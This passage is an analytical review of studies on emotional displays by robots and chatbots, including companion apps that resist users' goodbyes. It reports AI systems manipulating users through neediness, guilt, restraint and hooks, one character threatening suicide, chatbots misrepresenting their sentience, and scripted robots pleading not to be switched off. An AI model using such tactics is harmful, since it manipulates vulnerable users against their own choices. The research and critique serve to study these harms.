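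That analysis supports the information account, but it relies on correlations between answers given in one sitting. It also does not explain why anger won more than sadness, since people thought the offer suited an angry David and a sad David about equally badly. Anger probably won more because it carries a threat. An angry opponent seems prepared to let the deal collapse, while a sad one might accept a bad deal unhappily.

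The researchers had stronger evidence from another game, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. A virtual opponent that typed its judgement, such as "I really don't like this outcome and I blame you for it", had the same effect as one that showed the matching emotion on its face. Typed and facial emotion also had similar effects in the 2011 negotiation. A machine may therefore get most of the benefit of an angry face by stating its complaint in words. Pity might depend more on the face, but the experiments did not test that.

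People were less willing to negotiate again with an angry David (4.3 out of 7) than with a happy one (5.6), and they rated the angry David the least cooperative of the five. A company with an angry sales agent might therefore get a better price once but lose the next sale.

### When people think a person is behind the face

If people read a face as information, its effect should depend on whether they think a person controls it. In *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions* (2013), de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale tested this with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earns 6 points if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 10. A player always earns more in a single round by not cooperating, but both do better over many rounds if they cooperate.

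The participants played 20 rounds against a virtual person. A cooperative version looked happy when both had cooperated and regretful after taking advantage of the participant. A competitive version looked pleased after taking advantage of the participant and regretful when both had cooperated. Half of the participants heard that a computer program was making the choices, and the others that another student was. A program made the choices in both cases, always copying the participant's previous move.

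| Who participants thought they were playing | Cooperation with the cooperative face | Cooperation with the competitive face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer program | 64% | 54% | 10 points (p = .27) |
| Another student | 73% | 55% | 18 points (p = .03) |

De Melo and colleagues conclude that the expressions had a clear influence only when people believed that a person was behind them. They based this on the difference being statistically significant with that belief and not without it, but the two differences should be compared with each other. The Duisburg result on enthusiasm for technology has the same weakness. Here the gap between the two differences is 8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −15 to 31 points calculated from the published figures, so the experiment does not establish that the belief mattered. The analysis also leaves out the 42 of 126 participants who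 had not seen both joy and regret. The faces appeared only after a participant had cooperated, so this excluded anyone who always betrayed the other player.

A second experiment in the same paper used the negotiation over mobile phones, with 78 people and an angry or neutral opponent. People again conceded more to the angry opponent, but the difference was significant only when they believed they faced another person.

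Together with the Japanese results, these experiments suggest that facial expressions can influence people who know they come from a program, though perhaps less than if people thought they came from a person. When a program determines the outcome of a negotiation, people have a practical reason to care about its expressions, whether or not they think it feels anything.

### Emotion shown for a cause

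The virtual opponents and the Japanese robot appeared to want something for themselves. A machine can also show emotion about someone or something else, as the onlooking Nao did when it sobbed over another robot's tower. People may find these displays easier to accept, because giving in benefits an animal, a person or the environment. De Melo and colleagues cite Brave, Nass and Hutchinson (2005), who found that people trusted a computer character more when its emotion concerned others than when it concerned itself.

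At Eindhoven University of Technology, Cees Midden and Jaap Ham studied whether a machine's disapproval could get people to save energy. *The persuasive effects of positive and negative social feedback* describes an experiment in which people ran loads on a simulated washing machine and received feedback on their choices. One version was *social feedback*, praise or disapproval from an iCat, the kind of robot that begged people not to switch it off in the 2007 experiment. The researchers compared this with *factual feedback* about the energy people were using.

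In *A robot that says bad!* (2009), social feedback from a robot changed people's behaviour more than factual feedback did, and negative feedback changed it more than positive. Social feedback also had more effect than factual feedback that came with an evaluation. This suggests that the robot's advantage did not come only from telling people whether they were doing well or badly, which a bare figure for energy use does not do.

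Negative feedback also worked better than positive feedback when it was purely factual, perhaps because it tells people that they need to change something. The robot's disapproval seems to add to this effect. *A persuasive robotic agent to save energy* describes three experiments with the same pattern, but the first two make the same comparisons as the 2009 paper, so the two papers probably share data. Midden and Ham (2014), in *The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent*, later reviewed several of their washing-machine studies to argue for using negative feedback in persuasion.

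These results are consistent with the robot's display working by giving people information. The iCat gave evaluative feedback on what people did and showed no need of its own that they could relieve. People may have saved energy without pitying the robot, either because they disliked being told off, even by a robot, or because the robot made the information harder to ignore. A robot that looked sad about the wasted energy would test whether sadness for a cause works better than disapproval. The washing-machine studies also had no real stakes, because the energy was simulated.

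### Chatbots that ask for donations

Chatbots built on language models can express sadness about a cause in as many ways as a person can. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, had 360 people in Britain and the European Union each talk for three minutes to a chatbot called Alex, which asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Alex ran on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers wrote eight versions by combining three pairs of traits:

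- The optimistic versions spoke of hope and success, and the pessimistic ones of loss and death.
- The authoritative versions spoke with confidence, and the submissive ones hesitated and apologised.
- The rational versions argued with statistics, and the emotional ones told personal stories full of grief or joy.

All eight had instructions to make up realistic data and stories, which a real charity could not honestly do. After the chat, each participant decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give to Alex's charity, then divided another €10 between that charity and one they had earlier named as their favourite.

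The eight versions did not differ reliably in how much money they raised (p = .07). Neither authority nor the choice between emotional and rational appeals made a clear difference. The two highest average donations went to versions that argued with statistics, and the two lowest to cheerful versions that told emotional stories.

People gave slightly more to the pessimistic chatbots than to the optimistic ones. Genç and colleagues report this difference as p = .05 and call it marginally significant, but the p-value calculated from their test statistic is .053, just above the usual threshold. They nevertheless write at one point in their discussion that people donated significantly more. About 180 people met each kind of chatbot, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations about four times out of five, but a difference of 0.2 only about half the time. Pessimism may therefore have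 raised donations a little, but the result is inconclusive.

The chatbots' pessimism changed how people felt more reliably than what they did, as in the experiment with the virtual woman who received shocks. Participants rated their own mood 1.9 points lower after talking to a pessimistic chatbot than after talking to an optimistic one, and felt less in control. They also found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and competent.

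The researchers suggest that people may have given money to relieve the bad mood that the chatbot had caused, an idea known as the *negative-state relief model*. They did not test this explanation, and they note that psychologists dispute the model. Participants in a better mood gave more, about €0.52 for each extra point, which at first seems to conflict with the model. But they rated their mood after deciding on the donation, and the model predicts that giving makes people feel better, so it is impossible to tell whether a good mood led to giving or giving led to a good mood.

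The same problem affects the strongest predictor of donations, people's empathy for the cause. Each extra point of empathy was associated with €1.89 more for the charity. Reported empathy did not differ across the eight versions, although the sadder ones should have increased it if Alex's sadness worked through pity. People who already cared about wildlife may have given more and expressed more empathy whatever Alex's tone. Some may also have reported more empathy because they had just given generously.

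The chatbot version closest to a plea was pessimistic, submissive and emotional, so it expressed grief hesitantly and apologetically. It ranked third in the first task and received the largest share when people divided the money between two charities. No two versions differed significantly in that second task, so the result is at most a reason to test such a chatbot again with more people and real money.

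It is also unclear how far people noticed Alex's traits. The researchers asked 193 other people to identify them after a three-minute chat. About 89 percent recognised whether Alex was optimistic or pessimistic, and 74 percent whether it was emotional or rational, but only 59 percent recognised whether it was authoritative or submissive. Only 38 percent of those who met the pessimistic, submissive and rational version recognised it as rational. The researchers think that gloomy language may seem emotional even when it comes with statistics. If so, part of the comparison between emotional and rational appeals was between two chatbots that both seemed emotional.

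No version of Alex asked for money in a neutral tone, so a donation gap between the gloomy and cheerful versions could mean that gloom helps, that cheerfulness hurts, or both. Alex also never asked for anything for itself, unlike a companion chatbot that reproaches a user for leaving. To compare the two kinds of appeal, an experiment would need the same chatbot to express the same sadness about endangered animals to some people and about being shut down for lack of funds to others.

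## Companion chatbots that object to a goodbye

Companion chatbots sometimes plead on their own behalf, particularly when a user is about to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied how such chatbots reply to a goodbye, then tested those replies on people. A 2025 Harvard Gazette article about their work takes its title from one of the replies, *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*

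People often tell a chatbot that they are leaving, although they could just close the app. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users sent a farewell message, and they were more likely to do so after a longer conversation. A goodbye gives the app a chance to respond before the user leaves.

### How the apps reply

The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps: the companion apps PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai, and the mental health and wellness app Flourish. In each conversation, the app answered four messages before the researchers sent a farewell chosen at random from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They opened a new account or a fresh conversation each time to stop the app from drawing on earlier chats. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer many characters, so the researchers picked popular ones at random.

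Two of the researchers then read the replies, drew up six categories of what they called emotional manipulation, and sorted the replies into them. They scored between 0.91 and 1 for agreement on every app, where 1 is complete agreement. Coders who had not devised the categories and did not know what the study was looking for would have been a stronger check.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
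|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
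| Restraint | Implies that the user may not go | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | None | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic. Only the tactic called emotional neglect is clearly a plea, since it combines a show of need with a request. The name is slightly confusing because the chatbot is the one that appears neglected.

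Accounts of the study disagree about how common manipulative replies are. The Harvard Gazette gives more than 37 percent, and some other summaries give 43. In the third version of their preprint, the researchers report 37.4 percent, which covers only the five apps that produced such replies:

(118 + 114 + 62 + 53 + 27) ÷ 1,000 = 37.4%.

Flourish used none of the tactics in 200 conversations. Including it lowers the share to 374 of 1,200 replies, or 31.2 percent. The 43 percent figure probably comes from an earlier draft, because the closing discussion of the third version still refers to nearly half of all replies. The number of apps varies for a similar reason. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, which summarizes a later paper by De Freitas, mentions five platforms, all of which used the tactics, and leaves out Flourish.

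The rate varied widely between apps. PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59 percent of goodbyes, Talkie to 57 percent, Replika to 31 percent, Character.ai to 26.5 percent and Chai to 13.5 percent. The average of 37.4 percent counts each app equally, however many users it has, so it is not the chance that a typical user will get such a reply. On apps with many characters, the share also depends on which characters the researchers picked.

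Pleas were much rarer than the headline figure suggests. Emotional neglect appeared in 79 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, or about 8 percent. The most common tactic was the mildest, with questions like "You're leaving already?" that a friend might well ask without manipulating anyone. The researchers did not count how often people respond to each other's goodbyes in this way. They also wrote the farewells themselves and sent them after very short conversations, so the apps might respond differently to someone they have talked to every night for a year.

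### Testing the replies on people

In a May 2025 experiment, the researchers tested whether these replies keep people talking. They analysed data from 1,161 Americans, each of whom chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A message then told participants that their required time was over and that they should say goodbye with one of three lines, such as "I'm going to head off now". They could leave after Jessie's reply or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

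Each group received a different reply, fixed in advance. In the control condition, Jessie said goodbye and wished the person a calm and peaceful day. The other five groups each received one of the tactics in the table, in wording taken from the real apps. The experiment left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Everyone saw the same button for ending the conversation.

| Jessie's reply | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent | Words written |
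|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye (control) | 15.9 s | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 s | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63.3 s | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 s | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 s | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 s | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five tactics increased all three measures, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of the increases (p = .001 or less). The researchers summarise the largest as "up to 14x". This comes from the number of messages people sent after Jessie said she had one more thing to say:

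(3.60 − 0.23) ÷ 0.23 = 14.7.

The increase was more than 14 times the control group's average, and the total was nearly 16 times as high. These multiples are so large mainly because the control group sent almost nothing, about one message for every four people. The hook produced an average of 3.4 extra messages and 82 extra seconds per person. The messages were short, about five words each, and many were just questions such as "Sure what is it?"

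Neediness also kept people chatting longer, but it was the least effective tactic. The plea "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" added 26 seconds (95% interval roughly 12 to 40) and 0.7 messages to the chat. Cohen's d for the added time is 0.38, between a small and a medium effect. The hook kept people 56 seconds longer than the plea did (interval about 36 to 76 seconds).

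The plea also did no better than "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" Both replies object to the goodbye, but only the plea claims that the chatbot needs the user. The milder reply did better by 1 second, with an interval that allows either to be up to about 20 seconds better. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to measuring emotional leverage, and the experiment detected none. The comparison is imperfect because the milder reply also expresses some disappointment and does not ask the person to stay.

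The control reply, "Goodbye and take care", may make the tactics look more powerful than they are because it gives people nothing to answer. Four of the five tactics ask a question, promise more or make a demand. An ordinary question such as "What are you doing tonight?" might also have kept people writing. A control group that received one would show how much of the effect comes from emotion and how much from giving people something to respond to.

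The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, at the end of a paid session, rather than letting them decide. Some may have been happy to go on chatting and others impatient to finish, so their responses could differ in either direction from those of a user who really wants to go to bed. The researchers paid a bonus of 17 cents for each extra minute but did not mention it until afterwards, so participants did not stay to earn it.

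### Curiosity, anger and good manners

The researchers tested four feelings as mediators, or possible ways a reply might affect what people did. After the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how curious, angry, guilty and eager to enjoy more of the chat they had felt just after Jessie's reply.

Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hook on all three measures. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that annoyed people wrote back sharply and left. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain any of the effects. The needy reply had a negative effect through curiosity, apparently because it made people less interested in what Jessie would say next, and this worked against its other effects.

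The conversations show the same difference. The researchers read a sample of about 50 conversations for each tactic, all from people who had written at least one more message. Everyone in the sample who received the hook expressed curiosity, compared with 2 percent of those who received the plea. Twenty-one percent of those who answered the plea reacted negatively, and one wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

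Of those who answered the plea, 54 percent were polite. In one conversation, Jessie pleaded again, saying "I fear being left alone again", and the participant offered reassurance and wrote, "You take care of yourself too". Across the five tactics, three quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. Their messages still counted as engagement, although a person who says goodbye again because the chatbot seems upset has spent a few more seconds with it without doing what it asked.

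Politeness may explain more of the results than the four mediators do, but the researchers did not measure it as a mediator. They had expected guilt to play little part because it usually arises between people who are close, and people don't become close to a stranger in 15 minutes. But someone who answers a plea out of politeness may not describe the feeling as guilt. The researchers measured guilt with questions about, for instance, remorse and wanting to apologise, which people may be reluctant to admit feeling towards a chatbot.

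A second experiment tested the same hook and control on 1,160 people, chosen to represent the American population, after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hook worked equally well at both times. People who received it were more curious than the control group (about 68 versus 51 out of 100) but did not expect to enjoy the conversation more.

The researchers take this as confirmation that curiosity drives the effect, but measured curiosity accounts for only a small part of it, about 6 seconds after the long chat and 7 after the short one. If the hook added about as much time as in the first experiment (82 seconds), that is less than a tenth of the total. Ratings made after the conversation may be too rough to capture what people felt. People may also have asked what the "one more thing" was because that is the usual reply in conversation, whether or not they cared much about the answer.

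In an abstract for an August 2026 talk (HBS AI Institute, *The Prompt*, 2026), De Freitas adds that perceiving manipulative intent reduces the engagement that comes from curiosity. The abstract contains no figures. If the result holds, the hook works well partly because it doesn't look like an attempt to influence anyone.

### What the replies cost the company

After the first experiment, one participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, and other participants called their versions of the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". One said it was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left. The posts appeared on a forum for workers on the platform where the researchers recruited all their participants, so some people in the later experiments may have known what to expect.

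The reactions led the researchers to run a third experiment on the risks to companies, with 1,137 people from another representative sample. Participants imagined using an app from an invented company and read a short exchange in which the user said goodbye and the chatbot gave one of the five manipulative replies or a neutral "Okay. That's all for now". They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, and how much the company deserved legal consequences.

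| Chatbot's reply | Intention to stop using the app | Intention to criticise it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 |

Participants saw all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, and this perception was the strongest link between the replies and their drawbacks for a company. The plea was a poor choice for a company because it kept people talking for the shortest time of the five tactics and raised their intention to leave the app by 24 points. The hook kept them talking longest and raised neither of the intentions in the table.

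Readers of the mildest tactic, the reply "You're leaving already?", judged the company more liable than readers of the neutral reply did (66 against 58, p = .029), although the researchers later write that the two replies did not differ on any risk.

All of these negative effects are intentions that people reported after reading a couple of lines in an app they did not use. Even after the neutral reply, they rated their intention to stop using it at 46 out of 100, which suggests that the scale partly measured their lack of interest in such an app. Someone who has spent months with a companion has more to lose by leaving. To measure how many users a reply drives away, a company would have to compare how many come back after each kind of reply. Companies could easily run this test on their own apps, but they have little reason to publish the results.

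### A commercial product and a laboratory robot

Horstmann and colleagues wrote the frightened Nao's plea to test its effect on people. The replies in the audit came from commercial apps, and nobody outside the companies knows why the apps produce them. De Freitas and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including training that rewards engagement, instructions from developers and unintended effects of fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a language model to its task. A model trained on human conversation and fiction might also have learned to act like a jealous lover without anyone asking for it. The researchers cite Flourish as evidence that such replies are avoidable.

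The Nao's plea was also easier to grant than a chatbot's. A student could leave the robot on and walk out of the room, but a user who gives in to a chatbot has to keep writing, which takes more and more time. This may be one reason the Nao's plea seemed to change what three in ten people did, while people mostly answered the needy Jessie by saying goodbye again. Another possible reason is that the Nao claimed to be in danger. Someone who switches off a robot may believe they are ending something, but the user of a companion app can come back the next day.

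Some of the students who spared the Nao mentioned curiosity, but more mentioned pity. With Jessie, curiosity was the main reason people stayed longest, and guilt had no measurable effect. But the students explained their choice in their own words, while Jessie's partners rated each feeling on a scale, so the different question formats may explain part of the contrast.

The experiment with Jessie tested the apps' replies as fixed lines, much like the Nao's. If a person wrote back, though, GPT-4 generated the rest of the conversation and could plead again, unlike in the robot studies. The averages in the table therefore combine the effects of the first reply and everything that followed it.

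### Companions that seem to need care

In a May 2026 working paper, De Freitas offers an explanation for why people might give in to a companion's neediness. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary, he starts from attachment theory, which describes how people form bonds with those who comfort and protect them. Such bonds have four marks: people want to stay close to the other, feel distress when separated, turn to the other for comfort, and draw enough security from the relationship to explore the world.

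De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four. In a study of 14 Replika users, people made the chatbot part of their routines at lunch or before bed. In another, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they respond instantly, rarely reject anyone and adapt to the user more than a person would. He thinks attachment can become harmful, for example when an update abruptly changes how the companion behaves, but isn't harmful in itself.

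De Freitas has more recently suggested that people also become attached to companion chatbots as carers. The chatbots behave as if they had feelings, and users can come to feel responsible for them. Interviewed for Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas and other researchers discuss a line of such machines going back to the Tamagotchi, the electronic pet that children had to feed and clean. Unlike a Tamagotchi, which needed attention to stay alive, a companion chatbot needs nothing from its user, but it can claim to be lonely in words that suit that user.

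If this account is right, guilt should keep people talking, but it did not do so with Jessie. The account could still be right if the urge to care develops only over a long relationship. The experiment that varied the length of the chat does not test this, because it compared 5-minute chats with 15-minute ones and used the hook instead of the plea. A better test would randomly vary how a companion responds to goodbyes from people who have used it for months, but this raises ethical problems if the researchers expect the plea to hurt them.

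Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots when they were about 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Several described feeling responsible for their companion, as De Freitas expects. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. She came to think he might need company more than she did, because he could feel alive only by talking to her. A man told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

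Goodbyes affected some users more strongly than they affected Jessie's partners. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after an exam said that the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". Another tried to end a relationship with a character on Character.ai, and the character replied that it would kill itself if she left. She said this had scared her even though the character was not a real person, and that she was now afraid to try another such relationship. Her reaction fits the drawbacks that readers reported for the needy reply.

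One participant said her companion blocked her whenever they argued, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay for more.

These accounts cannot show how often companions behave like this or how much a plea changes what people do. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from people who had posted about their relationships online, and participants chose which chats to share. The relationships also differed widely. The woman who hesitated over deleting Replika had earlier told it that she wanted to go out and talk to people, and it encouraged her to go but added that it would always be there.

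Chat records offer evidence on a larger scale, though not from experiments. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes long exchanges between people and chatbots. It estimates that, after a message in which a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, conversations tended to continue for over 50 percent longer than after other messages. After romantic messages from either side, they tended to continue for more than twice as long. These estimates account for how far into the conversation each message came. But someone deeply involved may both draw claims of sentience from a chatbot and stay longer, so the claims may not be what kept people there.

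Researchers have begun to treat displays of need as a design fault. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes anxiety about attachment and a tendency to make users feel protective in its list of potentially harmful traits. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companions, recommends that chatbots not show jealousy, neediness or distress when a user disengages. This would rule out the needy reply and probably the restraining one, but would still allow the hook, which kept people chatting longest.

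As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the farewell experiments. Newer work tests the chatbots instead of their users. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, includes scenarios in which a user wants to stop and the chatbot might pressure them to continue. In one sample conversation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite plays a bartender whose customer asks to pay and not to be talked into staying. The bartender closes the tab and wishes him a safe trip home, but few people think to make such a request when they say goodbye to a chatbot.

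## What makes the effect larger or smaller

The needy reply from the companion chatbot Jessie had a larger effect than a neutral goodbye but not than the milder "You're leaving already?", so whether the plea seemed to work depended on the comparison. Experiments with robots raise the same problem, so the comparison condition needs attention before any feature of the machine, the situation or the person.

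### Silence, a request or another emotion

| Experiment | The machine's display | Comparison | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horstmann and colleagues | Nao pleaded to stay on | Silence | A request, a surprise |
| Briggs and Scheutz, first experiment | Nao protested and sobbed | Immediate obedience | Reasons, repeated refusals |
| Slater and colleagues | Virtual woman protested, then slumped | Text answers without protest | Seeing and hearing her, her requests to stop |
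| Terada and Takeuchi | Mouth followed the offer | Straight mouth | Information about the offer |
| De Melo and colleagues | Anger, joy, sadness or guilt | No emotion, other emotions | Very little |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatbot said it needed the user | Neutral goodbye, four other replies | Something to answer |
| Genç and colleagues | Gloomy appeals | Cheerful appeals | No neutral version to compare |
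| Bartneck and colleagues (iCat and Lego robot) | Begged | None | Not applicable |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Nao pleaded to stay on | None | Not applicable |
| Rossmy and colleagues | Robot trembled | None | Not applicable |

None of the robots in the table made the same request in a flat voice, so the effects of the fear, the request and the surprise remain mixed together. Let S be the share of people who spare a silent robot, R the share who would spare one that calmly asks to stay on, and P the share who spare one that pleads in fear. Then

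P − S = (R − S) + (P − R).

In Duisburg, the plea's total effect was 28 points. Emotional leverage is only the part beyond what a calm request would have achieved, and the size of that part is unknown. If a calm request would have persuaded 10 percent of the students, the fear added 20 points, but if it would have persuaded 25 percent, the fear added only 5. An experimenter would need about 120 people in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a 15 percent success rate from a 30 percent one. That is nearly three times as many as heard the plea in Duisburg.

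Even a calm request would surprise people, because they don't expect a robot that has just finished its questions to mention the off switch. In interviews after the experiment by Őrsi and his colleagues, 51 of 106 students described surprise. An experimenter could measure the effect of surprise with a robot that says something equally unexpected but asks for nothing, such as that its battery is at 40 percent. If people paused as long after that remark as after a plea, hesitation times would be weak evidence of pity.

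In the negotiation experiment by de Melo and colleagues, the control came closest to differing only in emotion, and the angry opponent's advantage over the neutral one was uncertain. Jessie's plea did no better than the milder objection. Emotional displays may therefore have a smaller effect when the control is closer to the same message without the emotion, as one would expect if part of their effect comes from requests and surprise. But these are only two cases, from quite different settings.

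An experiment's choice of comparison groups limits what it can show about a *moderator*, a feature of the machine, the situation or the person that makes the effect larger or smaller. Suppose people spare a humanoid robot more often than a box on wheels when both plead. If the gap is the same when both are silent, the human shape makes people gentler without making the plea any stronger. To check this, an experimenter needs to test each robot with and without the plea, which takes four groups. Horstmann and colleagues used such a design to compare a chatty Nao with a businesslike one. Most other studies of moderators have only the groups with the plea.

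### The robot's body and voice

Two follow-ups to the tower experiments at Tufts tested whether a protesting robot needs a human-like body or voice. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (2014), Briggs, Gessell and colleagues gave the orders to a robot that had watched a Nao build the red tower. This robot was either another Nao or an iRobot Create, a wheeled machine related to the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which the researchers had built up to about the Nao's height. Both protested in the same words on the builder's behalf, but the Create could not kneel or put its head in its hands, so the two differed in how they could show distress as well as in shape.

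In the 2015 experiment by Briggs and colleagues, a Nao robot defended its tower either aloud or in text on a laptop that beeped with each new message. In the text version, the robot still knelt and lowered its head, but a crying emoticon on the screen replaced the sobs.

| Year | Robot taking the orders | Protest | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Nao | Spoken | 4 of 13 (31%) |
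| 2014 | Create | Spoken | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| 2015 | Nao | Spoken | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| 2015 | Nao | Written | 11 of 21 (52%) |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The 2014 paper reports a one-sided p-value of .45 for appearance, and the 2015 paper reports a two-sided p-value of .54 for the form of the protest, although it describes the test as one-way.

The 2014 study was too small to support its conclusion that robots will not need a human-like appearance for people to take them seriously as moral agents. The share of people who spared the tower was 9 percentage points higher for the Nao than for the Create, with a 95% interval from −24 to 42. Given that three people spared it for the Create, eight of the 13 people with the Nao would have had to do so for the researchers' test to give a p value below .05. That is a difference of 40 points, as large as the whole effect of protesting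 in the first tower experiment. If a human-like body had added 20 points to the protest's effect, the study would probably not have detected it. Reliably detecting a difference between 20 and 30 percent would have required about 290 people in each group.

The 2014 experiment also had no condition in which the Create obeyed without protest. Three of 14 participants refused when the Create protested, compared with none of the ten control participants in the first tower experiment. The evidence for a difference is weak (p = .24), so it is uncertain whether the less humanlike robot's protest had any effect.

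A null result from a small study can rule out only very large differences, because small groups vary a lot by chance. Across the seven groups in the Tufts series that met a protesting robot, the share who spared the tower ranged from 21 to 62 percent, a spread consistent with chance (p of about .36). Altogether, 45 of 106 people spared it. The 2014 Nao, which defended another robot's tower, used the same script as the onlooker in the earlier third experiment, but 31 percent of people spared the tower in one study and 50 percent in the other.

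The 2015 paper's interpretation of its data is also doubtful. The researchers ran an additional Bayesian analysis, which estimates how plausible each possible size of difference is, and concluded that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant than writing. But the share of people who spared the tower was 14 percentage points higher after the written protest, with an interval from −15 to 44, so it remains unclear which version has the larger effect. The researchers may have coded sparing the tower as 1 and then read the results as if toppling it were 1, which would reverse the sign. They also assigned people to the two versions by alternating days instead of randomly assigning each person.

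People's reasons differed more between the spoken and written protests than their behavior did. Six people who heard the spoken protest explained why they left a tower standing, and four of them mentioned the robot's emotional display. After the written protest, ten of the 11 who spared the tower mentioned the robot's reluctance and only one mentioned its crying posture. Writing seems to have removed much of the distress without making the protest less effective, which suggests that many people were responding to the robot's refusal. The groups are too small to confirm this, and the same people might have cited the crying if they had heard it.

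In the 2014 experiment, by contrast, five of the six people who gave reasons were worried about distressing the robot or uneasy about forcing it. The sixth, who had given up on the robot without thinking it had much of a mind, wrote, "I doubted that it would ever knock down the red tower".

A human-like body may even make a robot's protests less effective. People thought the 2014 Nao was more obliged to obey than the Create (7.0 against 5.2 out of 9, p = .04). Briggs and colleagues had expected people who credited a robot with more agency to think it less bound to obey, but they point out that people have duties at work too. One participant thought robots should follow commands "in spite of their personal feelings". The researchers tested many questions, so a single p value of .04 is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a robot could seem both more like a person and more like a subordinate.

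### A robot in the room or on a screen

Most people who meet a pleading machine will probably do so on a screen. *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* (Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues, 2015) compared a physical robot with a simulated one at the University of Manitoba. Each participant played Sudoku with a Nao robot that made small talk between turns. After about five minutes the robot began to jerk, stutter and talk nonsense. It eventually said that it had a computer virus and was afraid of losing its memory if someone fixed it, and asked the participant not to tell the researcher. A bored-looking researcher then came in and reset it with a pretend button on its head. About ten seconds later it introduced itself in a different voice and asked the participant's name.

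The researchers wrote the story with an artist's help and tested it in pilots. People found the robot more believable when it made idle gestures, used filler words such as "um", and said it did not want to forget.

Twelve people played with a physical Nao robot, 14 saw an animated copy on a computer screen, and 13 saw the copy on a live video of the table in front of them. While the robot was restarting, participants rated how strongly they felt each of 24 emotions, such as "sympathetic", "troubled" and "warm", from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 24 to 120.

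| Robot | Frightened and reset | Average empathy score | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Yes | 66 | 16 |
| Animated, on video of the table | Yes | 56 | 11 |
| Animated, on a screen | Yes | 55 | 7 |
| Physical | No | 55 | 9 |

The last row comes from a preliminary study in which 12 people played Sudoku with a healthy robot until the researcher ended the session. This is the only control group that saw no distress, and its members met the physical robot. The fear and the reset raised empathy scores for the physical robot by 11 points, with a p value almost exactly at .05. The two animated robots scored no higher than the healthy physical one, and Seo and colleagues wonder whether people felt any empathy for them at all. Testing this would require a control group that meets a healthy animated robot.

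Both studies report a group of 12 people who met the frightened physical robot, with the same average and spread, so they are probably the same people. If they happened to be unusually soft-hearted, the studies would overstate both the effect of the fear and the advantage of the physical body. Scores for the physical robot also varied more than scores for the others. Allowing for that, its advantage over the on-screen robot is still statistically significant (p of about .04), but its advantage over the robot on video is not (p of about .09).

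The animated robots also took up less of the participant's view and made no motor noise, which could explain the gap. The questionnaire also measures warmth and kindness, which people might feel towards any pleasant Sudoku partner. This may be why a robot that came to no harm scored 55.

The researcher did the resetting while the participants only watched, and higher empathy might not have made them any slower to press the button themselves. This makes the result hard to compare with the Tufts experiments, where people gave the orders, or with the London one, where a virtual woman on a wall-sized screen made many people want to stop. The result is some evidence that a physical body increases sympathy, but the study didn't measure how much that sympathy changes what people do.

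### An option, an order or two conflicting requests

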